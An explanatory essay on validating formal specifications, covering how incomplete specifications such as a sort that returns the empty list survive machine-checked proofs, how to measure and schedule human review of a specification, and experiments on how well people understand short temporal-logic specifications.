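# How large a formal specification can get before human reviewers stop understanding it

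## What people must still check when a machine checks the proof

A formal specification describes required or allowed behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Engineers write one when testing does not give them enough confidence. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Proofs about real programs can run to thousands of small steps, so people usually construct them with a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) or Lean that checks each step against the rules of a logic.

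Validation is separate from verification. It means judging whether the specification describes what people want and fits the world in which the system will work. A system can pass verification and still be useless or dangerous because its specification was wrong.

### A sorting function with a missing requirement

Suppose somebody wants a function that takes a list of numbers and returns it in ascending order. An obvious first specification is "the output is in order", or more exactly:

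> for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification for every input, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. The online notes *Sorting algorithms*, which readers can step through in Coq, include this function, and Coq accepts a correct one-line proof that its output is always in order.

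The specification lacks a second requirement, that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times:

> for every x, the count of x in the output = the count of x in the input

Without the words "the same number of times", the specification would let a sorting function drop repeated elements. The quicksort *Case Study* for F*, a programming language for verified software, requires only that the output be in order and have the same members as the input, which it describes as a bit weak when elements repeat. A function could meet that requirement and still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

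Experienced people make this mistake too. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a paper by Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz that collects errors from published work on program correctness. Several sorting specifications required the output to be in order but not to be a rearrangement of the input, so a program that fills the array with zeros would satisfy them. Gerhart and Yelowitz acknowledge that some such specifications were never meant to be complete. They also include an error of Gerhart's own. She had proved correct a program for magic squares (grids whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum), but had forgotten to require that an N by N grid contain the numbers from 1 to N², so a grid of zeros would meet the specification. The proof for a real magic square is difficult, and by her account she became so absorbed in it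 that she never finished the specification. The two also pass on a story about a professor who set the same incomplete requirements as homework and got the all-zeros program back from a student.

A better proof could not have exposed the gap. A proof assistant takes the specification as the goal, and the proof only has to reach that goal. A requirement that nobody wrote down is not part of the goal, so no step of the proof can fail because of it. If anything, the omission makes the proof easier. The function that returns the empty list can be proved to meet the specification in one line, while a real sorting function needs several auxiliary results.

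Trying to prove that a program is correct tends to reveal missing assumptions, but it does much less to reveal requirements that nobody stated. *Sorting algorithms* also covers insertion sort, which takes elements one at a time and puts each in its place in an already sorted list. The first attempt to prove that this works gets stuck when the new element is not less than or equal to the next one in the list. The proof then has to conclude that the next element is less than or equal to the new one, which follows only if, for any two elements, at least one is less than or equal to the other. With that assumption, which mathematicians call totality, the proof succeeds.

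Reading a proof can still help an attentive person notice a faulty specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz discuss a published specification for a program that should set a flag to 0 if a number is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal version has two parts, one beginning "if the flag is 0" and the other "if the flag is 1", so a program that sets the flag to 2 satisfies both. They noticed that the original program could be proved correct without using the condition on its input, which ought to look odd. They thought somebody working by hand would probably have seen this, but might have missed it if a machine had produced the proof and nobody had inspected it carefully.

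Even the repaired sorting specification may leave out something people want. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington course slide, says that a stable sort, which keeps elements with equal keys in their original order, needs an even more complicated specification. Somebody who sorts e-mails by date and then by sender probably expects each sender's messages to stay in date order. A reviewer who has only the formula cannot tell whether the omission is an error, because that depends on what the users wanted.

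### Why the proof can go unread

A person judging a verified system may face a specification, a set of assumptions about the system's surroundings, and a proof. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) explained why reviewers don't have to read the proof by separating two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", asks whether every step follows from the rules, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", asks whether the formal statement means what its author claims. No machine can answer the second question, because the author's claim is informal.

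Pollack's answer to the first question depends on a simple checking program. The tools that search for proofs are large and full of shortcuts, but they can write out the complete list of steps for a much smaller program to check. Somebody has to read and trust that small program, but only once for all the proofs it will check, and other people can write competing checkers. The checker's size matters. Pollack recalls J Moore saying of NQTHM, an early theorem prover, that until one particularly long proof was added, a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs than the prover's code, because the code was longer.

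To answer the second question, a person must check the assumptions, the statement of the theorem, and the definitions it uses, including any further definitions those depend on. The definitions are easy to underrate. Suppose the sorting specification reads "the output is in order and is a permutation of the input". A reviewer who knows what a permutation is may accept this without checking how the specification defines the word. Gerhart and Yelowitz list three facts that people commonly use about permutations: every list is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is again a permutation. All three also hold if "is a permutation of" is defined as "has the same sum as", but a function that meets the specification under that definition could turn [3, 1, 3] into [2, 2, 3].

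Pollack also cautions that the reviewer depends on two tools. One lists the assumptions, since the full proof is too long to search by eye. The other prints the statement in readable notation, and if the printed formula differs from the one the checker worked on, reading it carefully doesn't help.

Reviewers must check requirements against what people want, but they must check assumptions against how the program's surroundings behave. For example, totality, the assumption that x ≤ y or y ≤ x for any two values, holds for whole numbers. It fails for the floating-point numbers in most computers, because they include a special "not a number" value, and x ≤ y is false whenever either side is that value. If a list contains this value, the proof about insertion sort is still correct but doesn't apply to that list.

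The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification, the verification tools (the checker, the compiler and the build system), and the software and hardware on which the system runs. They treat assumptions about the environment as part of the specification, but keeping the two separate is more convenient here because the person who knows what users want from a program often doesn't know how its network behaves.

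Many verified systems come with several descriptions of the same behaviour at different levels of detail. Refinement is a proof that every behaviour of a detailed description is allowed by a more abstract one. For example, insertion sort is a detailed description of sorting that refines the abstract description "in order, with equal counts". A reviewer may need to read only the abstract description, because whatever holds for all of its behaviours also holds for the detailed one. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) used refinement to connect the C code of an operating-system kernel to an abstract specification, but assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. Refinement does not correct errors in the abstract description. If that description is only "the output is in order", a function that always returns the empty list refines it.

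None of this removes the need for validation, and there is reason to think that no purely mechanical method will. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, notes that a machine can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user had in mind, because the user expressed it in ordinary language. *Sort*, a chapter of Appel's *Verified Functional Algorithms* (2026), quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on the same point: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter suggests a partial remedy, stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. To specify that a list is in order, for example, one version might compare only neighbouring elements and the other every pair. This is a good way to catch a mistake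 in either formula, but it would not have caught the missing requirement, since both versions allow the empty list.

### What it means to understand a specification

A reviewer's feeling of having understood a specification is weak evidence that they did, so a usable definition of understanding needs tasks with right and wrong answers. For the purposes of review, a reader understands a specification if they can say whether a given behaviour is allowed, predict a consequence of the specification, and notice a planted error or omission.

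The first ability is the easiest to test. For the input [3, 1, 3], the candidate specifications above give these answers:

| Output | In order | In order, same members | In order, same sum | In order, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| [ ] | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| [0, 0, 0] | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
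| [1, 3] | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| [2, 2, 3] | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| [3, 1, 3] | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people on linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time. They showed people a formula and a sequence of states, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. They also asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas.

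Predicting a consequence is harder, because the reader has to think about all allowed behaviours together. For example, the full sorting specification guarantees that the output is as long as the input, but the reader has to infer this from the requirement that every element occurs equally often in both. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an experiment that tested this kind of inference. Participants saw a position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formal specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. A specification could fail because it permitted a losing plan or because no plan could meet it, and each case had an objectively correct answer. This task comes close to what reviewers do in practice, since they are usually concerned that a specification permits some bad behaviour.

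To test the last ability, an experimenter could delete the requirement about counts and see whether the reader notices. Or the experimenter could change ≤ to < in the definition of order. This small change leaves no permitted output for a list with a repeated element, since two equal elements cannot be in strictly ascending order. Omissions are probably harder to notice than changes like this, because there is no wrong symbol to see. To find them, Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended an "absurd program test", which means looking for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from the solution one has in mind. If that program is obviously not what anyone wanted, the specification is inadequate. Someone who tries this on "the output is in order" will probably find within a minute that a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

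Reading the symbols is a much weaker skill. A reader can correctly translate the order requirement into English ("each element is at most as large as every later one") without noticing that the input does not appear in it. Researchers have long treated these abilities as distinct. *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) listed reading, writing, understanding, translating and reasoning as separate activities in its first experiment. Test scores offer some evidence for the distinction. Siu and colleagues give figures from *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014), which studied how people read the specification language Z. Students in a class on specification and verification were right 89% of the time on the symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. The size of the drop means little by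 itself, because these were different questions rather than one question at three depths. Still, a test of the symbols alone would have made the class look considerably more competent than it was.

### The question of size

Specifications are worth reviewing partly because, as Fonseca and colleagues point out, they are often smaller and simpler than the implementation, so developers can become more confident that a specification is right by reading it. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, proposes ways of testing specifications and describes careful manual inspection as the only existing way to find errors in them.

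The amount of reading that a specification saves a reviewer varies greatly. In Appel's chapter, insertion sort consists of two functions of a few lines each. Its specification needs definitions of order and permutation and a statement that combines them, so reading it instead of the program saves almost nothing. But the same specification also fits quicksort, mergesort, or a thousand-line sorting program tuned for a particular processor, and reading it instead of that long program saves a great deal. Sorting is a favourable case because its purpose is simple and only the methods are complicated. A tax code has no comparably short statement of purpose from which all its rates and exceptions follow, so the specification of a program that calculates the tax has to contain them and may end up about as long as the program. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton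 and Perlis, 1979) already gave the complexity of many real programs' specifications as one reason why formal verification would be hard to justify.

Beyond some size, reviewers can presumably no longer say what a specification allows, predict what follows from it, or notice what is missing. It is much less clear what that size is. Siu and colleagues observe that researchers who call formal specifications interpretable sometimes add that they must not be too large or complex, without defining either term.

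How large a specification people can understand matters for a recent AI safety proposal. The proposal is to prove that an AI agent will behave acceptably within a world model, a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings and the effects of its actions. The proof would be only as reliable as the world model, so people would have to review the model, which might be far larger than any specification of a sorting function or a kernel.

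## Measuring a specification and planning its review

A planner can work out how much reading a particular specification requires, even without knowing the largest one that people can review well. The planner lists what people have to trust, measures it, chooses a reading rate, assigns readers, and then estimates how many errors the readers missed.

One small example can illustrate all of these steps. A bank wants to prove that transfers between its accounts never change the total amount of money and never push a customer past the overdraft limit. Below, s and t are states of the bank's records, a and b are accounts, and x is the amount to transfer. All amounts are in pence.

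```
state                 =  for each account a: balance(s, a) and pending(s, a)
limit                 =  50000
available(s, a)       =  balance(s, a) + pending(s, a) + limit
solvent(s)            =  ∀a. available(s, a) ≥ 0
total(s)              =  Σa. balance(s, a)
safe(s, t)            =  solvent(t) ∧ total(t) = total(s)
permitted(s, a, x)    =  x > 0 ∧ x ≤ available(s, a)
change(s, a, x)       =  s with balance(s, a) + x as the new balance of a
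transfer(s, a, b, x)  =  if permitted(s, a, x)
                         then change(change(s, a, −x), b, x) else s

theorem:  solvent(s) → safe(s, transfer(s, a, b, x))
```

The sign ∀a means "for every account a", Σa means "the sum over all accounts a", ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side holds, so does the right". In English, the theorem is that if every account is within its limit before a transfer, then every account is still within its limit afterwards, and the total is unchanged. The theorem is true, and a proof assistant would accept a short proof of it.

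### Listing what people have to trust

The list starts with the theorem and the nine definitions. It also has to include the unstated assumptions that the bank carries out one transfer at a time, that numbers never grow too large for the computer to store, and that the balances in the database are the ones the specification calls balance(s, a). The last items are the proof assistant and whatever turns the verified function into a running program.

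A good model for such a list is seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the operating-system kernel of that name. It is specific and written for technical readers with no background in verification. The proof does not cover about 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit may write to memory directly, unless somebody has separately verified its driver. For the part of the proof about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave, the page says that readers have to trust the team to have thought of all the necessary conditions, because the machine does not force them to be complete. For some processors, the compiler is no longer on the list because an automatic tool now checks its output.

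With such a list, a planner can give each item to somebody who can judge it. A kernel programmer can review 340 lines of assembly, but questions about devices that write to memory should go to a hardware engineer. For the bank, somebody who has run its database should judge whether transfers happen one at a time.

### Measuring what people have to read

Lines are the easiest thing to count, but the total depends on which lines are included. Tokeneer is an identification station with a fingerprint reader, which the company Praxis and the US National Security Agency developed as a public example of formal methods. *Predictive Software Measures based on Z Specifications* (Bollin and Tabareh, 2012) gives its formal specification as 11,356 lines of text, of which 4,808 are specification text proper. Planning from the first figure allows more than twice as much review time as planning from the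 second. Either might be reasonable, since the explanatory text also takes time to read and may make the formulas easier to follow.

The bank's specification gives these results, with the two-line definition of transfer counted as one line:

| Measure | Theorem alone | Theorem and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1 | 10 |
| Logical and arithmetic symbols | 1 | 14 |
| Deepest nesting | 3 | 4 |
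| Assumptions | 1 written | 1 written, at least 3 unwritten |
| Definitions | 3 named | 9 needed |

The symbol count leaves out the equals sign that introduces each definition, and treats "if, then, else" as one symbol. A symbol count depends less on layout than a line count does. *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers*, a 2026 study of proof-writing tools, found that every tool it tested proved fewer theorems as the theorems' symbol counts rose. But a formula that is hard for a program to prove may be easy for a person to read.

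Nesting depth is the number of operations that sit one inside another. In the theorem, transfer sits inside safe, which sits inside the arrow. Deep nesting presumably makes readers hold more in mind at once. An author can reduce the depth by naming the inner parts, but readers then have to look up the names, so this may only replace one difficulty with another.

The dependency closure of a statement is the set of all the definitions a reader must know to understand it, so it shows how much the reader has to look up. The theorem names only solvent, safe and transfer, but those use available, total, permitted and change, which in turn depend on limit and the definition of a state. The theorem therefore names only three of the nine definitions it depends on.

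The definition of available shows why this matters, because it counts pending deposits as money the customer can already spend. If a customer with an empty account and a £500 overdraft pays in a £1,000 cheque, the specification permits an immediate transfer of £1,500. If the cheque then bounces, the account is £1,000 past its limit. The proof cannot expose this mistake, because the check before a transfer and the guarantee about the result both use the same definition of available. The theorem also looks correct, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by reading that definition and knowing how cheques work.

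Closure is the best single measure of the five for review planning, but it has faults. It gives limit, which is one number, the same weight as transfer. It also needs a stopping point, because a full count would continue into the proof assistant's library for the definitions of addition and "at most". It seems reasonable to skip definitions that thousands of other proofs already use. Closure also doesn't measure how much the definitions depend on one another. In Tokeneer's specification, Bollin and Tabareh counted 3,295 declarations and predicates (conditions that must hold). They also counted 6,145 data dependencies, where one uses a value that another sets, and 132,088 control dependencies, where one determines whether another applies, or about 40 control dependencies for each declaration or predicate. Bollin and Tabareh wanted to predict properties of the program from the specification,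 and across 70 matched pieces, the number of declarations and predicates had a correlation of 0.81 with the length of the code. They did not test whether any of these counts predicts how well people understand the specification.

### Why the length of the proof is a poor guide

The largest study of specification size is about how much effort proofs take. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues wanted to predict the length of a proof from the statement it proves. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, which are proved statements used mostly as steps towards larger results, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The lemmas came from the seL4 verification and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library for the proof assistant Isabelle.

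In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues measured the size of a statement by its dependency closure, which is the number of different constants in the statement, plus the constants in their definitions, and so on. A constant in Isabelle is any named function or value, so both `available` and `limit` would count. They measured the size of a proof by the number of lines needed to establish the lemma, including the proofs of all the other lemmas it relies on. Otherwise, a result that follows in one line from a theorem with a very long proof would count as having a one-line proof.

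In each of six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis for JinjaThreads, a formal description of a dialect of Java, and fitted this curve, where x is the adjusted statement size explained below:

> lines of proof ≈ 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283.49

On this curve, a statement of size 100 needs about 3,100 lines of proof, one of size 200 about 8,400, and one of size 400 about 26,100. The blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) gives an intuitive reason. Proving that code preserves a property requires considering all the data that could affect the code and all the other code that could affect the data, and both grow with the system.

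The fit depends on an adjustment to the size measure. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017), which shares several authors with the original study, explains that people often state lemmas in more detail than the proof needs. The researchers therefore computed an "idealised" size that leaves out any definition the proof never uses. For JinjaThreads, Blanchette and colleagues found that the curve accounted for 35% of the variation in proof size with the raw measure and 71% with the idealised one.

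That adjustment makes sense for predicting proofs but would be a mistake in planning a review. The bank's theorem holds whatever the overdraft limit is, so its proof doesn't use the value of 50000 pence, and the idealised measure would drop it. If the limit had two extra zeros by mistake, every customer would have an overdraft of £50,000 and the proof would still go through. A proof is least likely to expose mistakes in the definitions it never unfolds, so reviewers should use the raw closure.

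The quadratic relation also varies a good deal between projects. When Blanchette and colleagues extended the analysis to all 215 articles in the archive, about half fitted the curve poorly or had too few lemmas to tell. About 50 fitted well, most of them about software, but even among the best-fitting articles the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. In an article on a family of formal languages, most lemmas had nearly the same statement size because each mentioned one large definition that made up most of that size. Shared definitions also reduce how much a reviewer has to read. If ten theorems each depend on 100 definitions and share 95 of them, the reviewer has 145 definitions to read, not 1,000.

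There are several reasons to doubt that the quadratic relation is even a rough guide to reading time. Klein and colleagues point out that Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but took centuries to prove. A short proof can be a sign that a requirement is missing, as with the sorting function, and that reviewers should spend more time. Reviewers can also skip the proof, however long it is. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports 1,054 machine-checked developments with a median length of 104 lines. In the longest, for a 55-line program, 1,108 lines replaced a one-line placeholder for the proof.

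AI is also making proofs much less work to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) estimates that its method saves an average of 71% of the human effort in a simulation where the AI completes proofs that experts have begun. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, thinks that verification projects which once took heroic effort might soon become mainstream, because language models can write the proofs and a checker can reject the bad ones. These advances don't shorten the specification and, if anything, will leave people with more and longer specifications to read.

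However, reading time may grow faster than the number of lines. The bank's nine definitions form 36 pairs that a reviewer could check for bad interactions, and a hundred definitions would form 4,950. Nobody would check every pair, and none of these studies measured reading time, so these counts are only a reason to treat the plans below as optimistic.

### Choosing a reading rate

Most of the evidence on reading rates comes from inspections of ordinary software. The method goes back to IBM in 1976, when Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure in which each participant first studies the material alone and a small team then goes through it together. He gave these rates, in lines an hour:

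| Material | Studying alone | Inspecting together |
|---|---|---|
| IBM systems software, design | 100 | 130 |
| IBM systems software, code | 125 | 150 |
| Insurance application, design | 898 | 652 |
| Insurance application, code | 709 | 539 |

The insurance application was a 4,439-line program at Aetna Life and Casualty. Its inspectors worked several times faster than IBM's and still found 82% of the known errors. They found 38 errors per thousand lines, later testing of the program's parts found 8 more per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. In one IBM case, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. The kind of material evidently matters a great deal, and a planner who copies an inspection rate from easy material will allow far too little time for hard material.

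Later studies looked at people who reviewed their own work in courses on the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record their time and mistakes in detail. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that slower reviews removed more defects, even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports a similar figure from the same kind of course, where design reviews caught 53% of the defects that programmers introduced during design.

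For requirements documents, the best figures come from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from 1987 to 1990. An average inspection had five people, covered 35 pages, took 28 staff hours, and found 4 major and 13 minor defects. At a typical 38 lines per page, that is over 1,300 lines for a meeting that the rules limited to two hours. Inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page, which agrees with what Kemerer and Paulk found about speed. However, this was not an experiment, and the longer documents may have had fewer defects per page to begin with.

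The laboratory's requirements documents also had many more defects per page than its code, about 1.7 compared with 0.3, according to a curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted to their results. A formal specification would probably have somewhat fewer, because lack of clarity was among the most common defects and a language with exact meaning removes some of it, though such a language does not prevent missing or mistaken requirements.

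The review rates probably carry over to formal text better than the detection rates do. Calculating a detection rate requires a count of all the errors, which these studies approximated by adding the errors that turned up later to those found in review. That works for code, because a test can show that a program does the wrong thing. But if testers take their expected results from a faulty specification, a program that follows it will pass. Errors in specifications can therefore stay hidden for longer, and a team that calculates its detection rate this way will overestimate it.

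The rates may not carry over directly to formal text, which may be denser than code. IBM inspected designs at a stage where one design statement would become three to ten instructions of code. Fagan seems to have counted lines of the eventual code, since his reports divided errors by the "projected" number of lines. If so, people who studied a design at 100 lines an hour read only 10 to 33 design statements an hour. The ratio of code to specification gives a rough idea of how a verified system compares. According to microkerneldude, the Ironclad Apps project has about two lines of code for each line of specification, and CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel, has nearly five. One of the six systems in the comparison has a specification slightly longer than its code.

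A review rate of 100 lines an hour is a reasonable starting point for a formal specification, but only a starting point. At that rate, each reader needs 50 hours for one pass through 5,000 lines, about the size of seL4's specification. Ironclad's specification, at 3,546 lines, would take about 35 hours.

| Lines an hour | Ironclad, 3,546 lines | 5,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71 hours | 100 hours |
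| 100 | 35 hours | 50 hours |
| 200 | 18 hours | 25 hours |

Fagan observed that teams found fewer errors after about two hours and recovered after a different activity, so he recommended sessions of at most two hours and no more than two a day. At that pace, one fifty-hour pass takes twelve and a half working days. Two readers who each make two passes need 200 hours in total, plus time for meetings and corrections. If the text is as dense as IBM's designs, one pass could take each reader 150 to 500 hours, three to ten times the estimate.

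It is better to test the review rate early. Team members can read a few hundred representative lines, record how long that took, and then answer questions about which behaviours the text allows. If they answer badly, they read too fast. Fagan likewise intended teams to use his figures for their first schedules and then replace them with their own records.

The plan should also leave time to review changes. Fagan's rule was to inspect everything again if corrections had affected more than 5% of the material. With formal text, the dependency closure gives a more exact rule. If the bank corrects `available`, reviewers need to look again at `solvent`, `safe`, `permitted`, `transfer` and the theorem, because all of them depend on it, but not at `total` or `change`.

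### Assigning the readers

Fagan recommended a team of four: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used larger teams for requirements, and Kelly and colleagues reported that teams of six or more were worthwhile there. They also reported that inspection teams found about three times as many defects per page of code as single reviewers did in audits. The comparison is loose because all of the audited code was new and much of the inspected code was reused, but it gives some reason not to rely on a single reviewer.

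The Ironclad Apps project at Microsoft Research verified whole server applications down to the machine code, with about 33,000 lines of proof. The developers report that two or more team members developed each specification and another reviewed it independently, which caught several errors before anyone had written the corresponding program. This arrangement is sensible and well timed, since correcting a specification later means repairing proofs as well. But the reviewer belonged to the same team and may well have shared its beliefs about what the applications were for.

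The bank specification should have one reader who is comfortable with the notation and another who knows how payments work. The first is more likely to notice that the theorem never requires the money to reach account b, so a function that leaves every balance unchanged would satisfy it. The payments reader is more likely to object to counting uncleared cheques. At least two people should read each important definition, because one person's review gives no information about what that person missed.

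Readers should write down their findings before they talk to each other, because the estimate in the next step depends on what each reader found alone, and nobody can reconstruct that after they meet. The meeting is still worth holding, since Fagan found that people noticed far fewer errors while studying alone than in the meeting that followed.

### Estimating what the readers missed

A team that knows its detection rate can estimate how many errors a review missed. In Fagan's example, an inspection that finds 10 errors at a detection rate of 50% leaves 10 more. A team reviewing its first large specification has no such rate, but it can estimate one by comparing the errors that two readers find.

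Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reader found 10 of the first reader's 20, or half. If the second reader is equally good at finding the errors that the first one missed, then 15 is half of all the errors, and there are 30:

> estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the readers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so an estimated 5 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

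With numbers this small, the answer is rough. If the readers had agreed on slightly more or slightly fewer errors, the estimate would have changed considerably:

| Errors both found | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |

Someone also has to decide whether two comments describe the same error, and a couple of these decisions can move the result to a different row.

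A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the readers are independent, meaning that an error one of them missed is no harder for the other to find. This assumption fails when they share a misunderstanding. Suppose the specification has 40 errors, and 10 of them come from treating pending deposits as money in the bank. Both readers believe the bank works this way, so neither reports any of the 10. On the other 30 they get the results above. The estimate is still that 5 errors remain, when in fact 15 do. Both lists, and therefore the estimate, would be the same if the misunderstanding had caused 100 errors instead of 10.

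The estimate can be far too low if some errors are harder to see than others, even when the readers share no particular mistake. Suppose each of two readers has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reader finds 18 easy errors and 2 hard ones, and about 16.4 errors are found by both. The estimated total is then 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. Together the readers have found 23.6 different errors, so less than one appears to remain, when in fact more than 16 do. Missing requirements are likely to be among the hard errors.

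Readers with different expertise can instead make the estimate too high. If the payments expert and the logician look for different things, they will find few of the same errors. An overlap of 5 instead of 10 raises the estimate to 60. A planner who wants both a varied team and a usable estimate could have two people with similar backgrounds read the same part with the same instructions, and add the specialists as extra readers.

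A high estimate from two such readers is a good reason to review the specification again. Readers who misunderstand the specification in the same way also produce a low estimate, so a low estimate is only a weak reason to stop. To find the errors they share, the team needs outside evidence, such as a review by someone who learned the subject elsewhere or the results of running the specification on real transfers.

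## How well people understand short formal specifications

Software inspection records give reading rates but don't measure how well people understand formal notation. Few experiments have tested this, and most used specifications of only a few lines. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or something similar, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

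In existing experiments, people did well on some short specifications and badly on others. Their performance seems to depend more on the question they had to answer than on the specification's length.

### Judging every plan that a specification allows

In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people had to judge whether every plan that met a specification would win. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measurable quantities change over time. A simple specification for such a game might be:

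> F[0,20] (blue is at the flag) ∧ G[0,30] (blue is not next to a red player)

F[0,20] means "at some time from step 0 to step 20", and G[0,30] means "at every time from step 0 to step 30". The formula requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and stay clear of red for 30. But to win, blue also has to bring the flag home, which the formula leaves out. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there meets the specification without winning, so the specification is invalid. If the flag were 25 steps away, the specification would also be invalid because no plan could meet it.

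The 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, with some members of formal methods research groups. They learned the notation and practised with feedback, then each judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned more for each correct answer. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, counting repeats, and operations nested two to four deep.

On average they judged 45% of cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. There were three possible answers, "valid" and two kinds of "invalid", so random guessing would score about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

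Scores varied widely between people. If everyone were equally able, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 points over 30 questions, so much of the 20-point spread must come from differences in ability. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The figures from this follow-up are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because much else had changed:

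- Blue only had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player.
- There were two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.
- Each person judged 10 cases.
- The specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols and nesting three to five deep.
- The analysis left out eight people who had given up, for example by rushing through the questions.

Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first study and 30% in the second. This correction is crude, because people in the first study leaned towards "valid", and leaving out those who gave up probably raised the second figure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that longer specifications are easier.

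Hurley and colleagues compared three groups. The first answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing anything. The second had to draw plans that met the specification before answering, either three winning plans for "valid" or one losing plan for "invalid". The third did the same, but software rejected any plan that broke the specification. The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, which is not a significant difference, and drawing roughly doubled the time people took. Only 13 to 15 people remained in each group, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of ten percentage points.

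The drawing task may also have called for the wrong examples. Three winning plans don't prove that a specification is valid, whereas a single losing plan that meets it is enough to prove it invalid. When the specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn plans that met it. They apparently understood the formula well enough to follow it, found some ways to win, and stopped looking. One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught, then checked whether the specification allowed that. This is much like Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test. A rule that reviewers must search for a bad behaviour before they approve anything would be worth testing.

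### Approving specifications that are wrong

In the first capture-the-flag study, most answers about valid specifications were correct, but most answers about specifications that permitted a loss were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and approved the specification once they found it. They also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula, and found that people again had more trouble when the correct answer was no. In the follow-up study, though, accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid, so this bias towards approval may vary with the task.

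The clearest evidence of approval bias comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), which tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten small functions, each with a one-line assertion that a language model had written about what the function returns. Participants had to assume the function was correct and judge whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

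One function takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, in order and without repeats. For this function, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, and only 10% rejected the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion sounds right but keeps repeats, because its expected answer includes every element of the first list that is also in the second. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion requires [1, 1].

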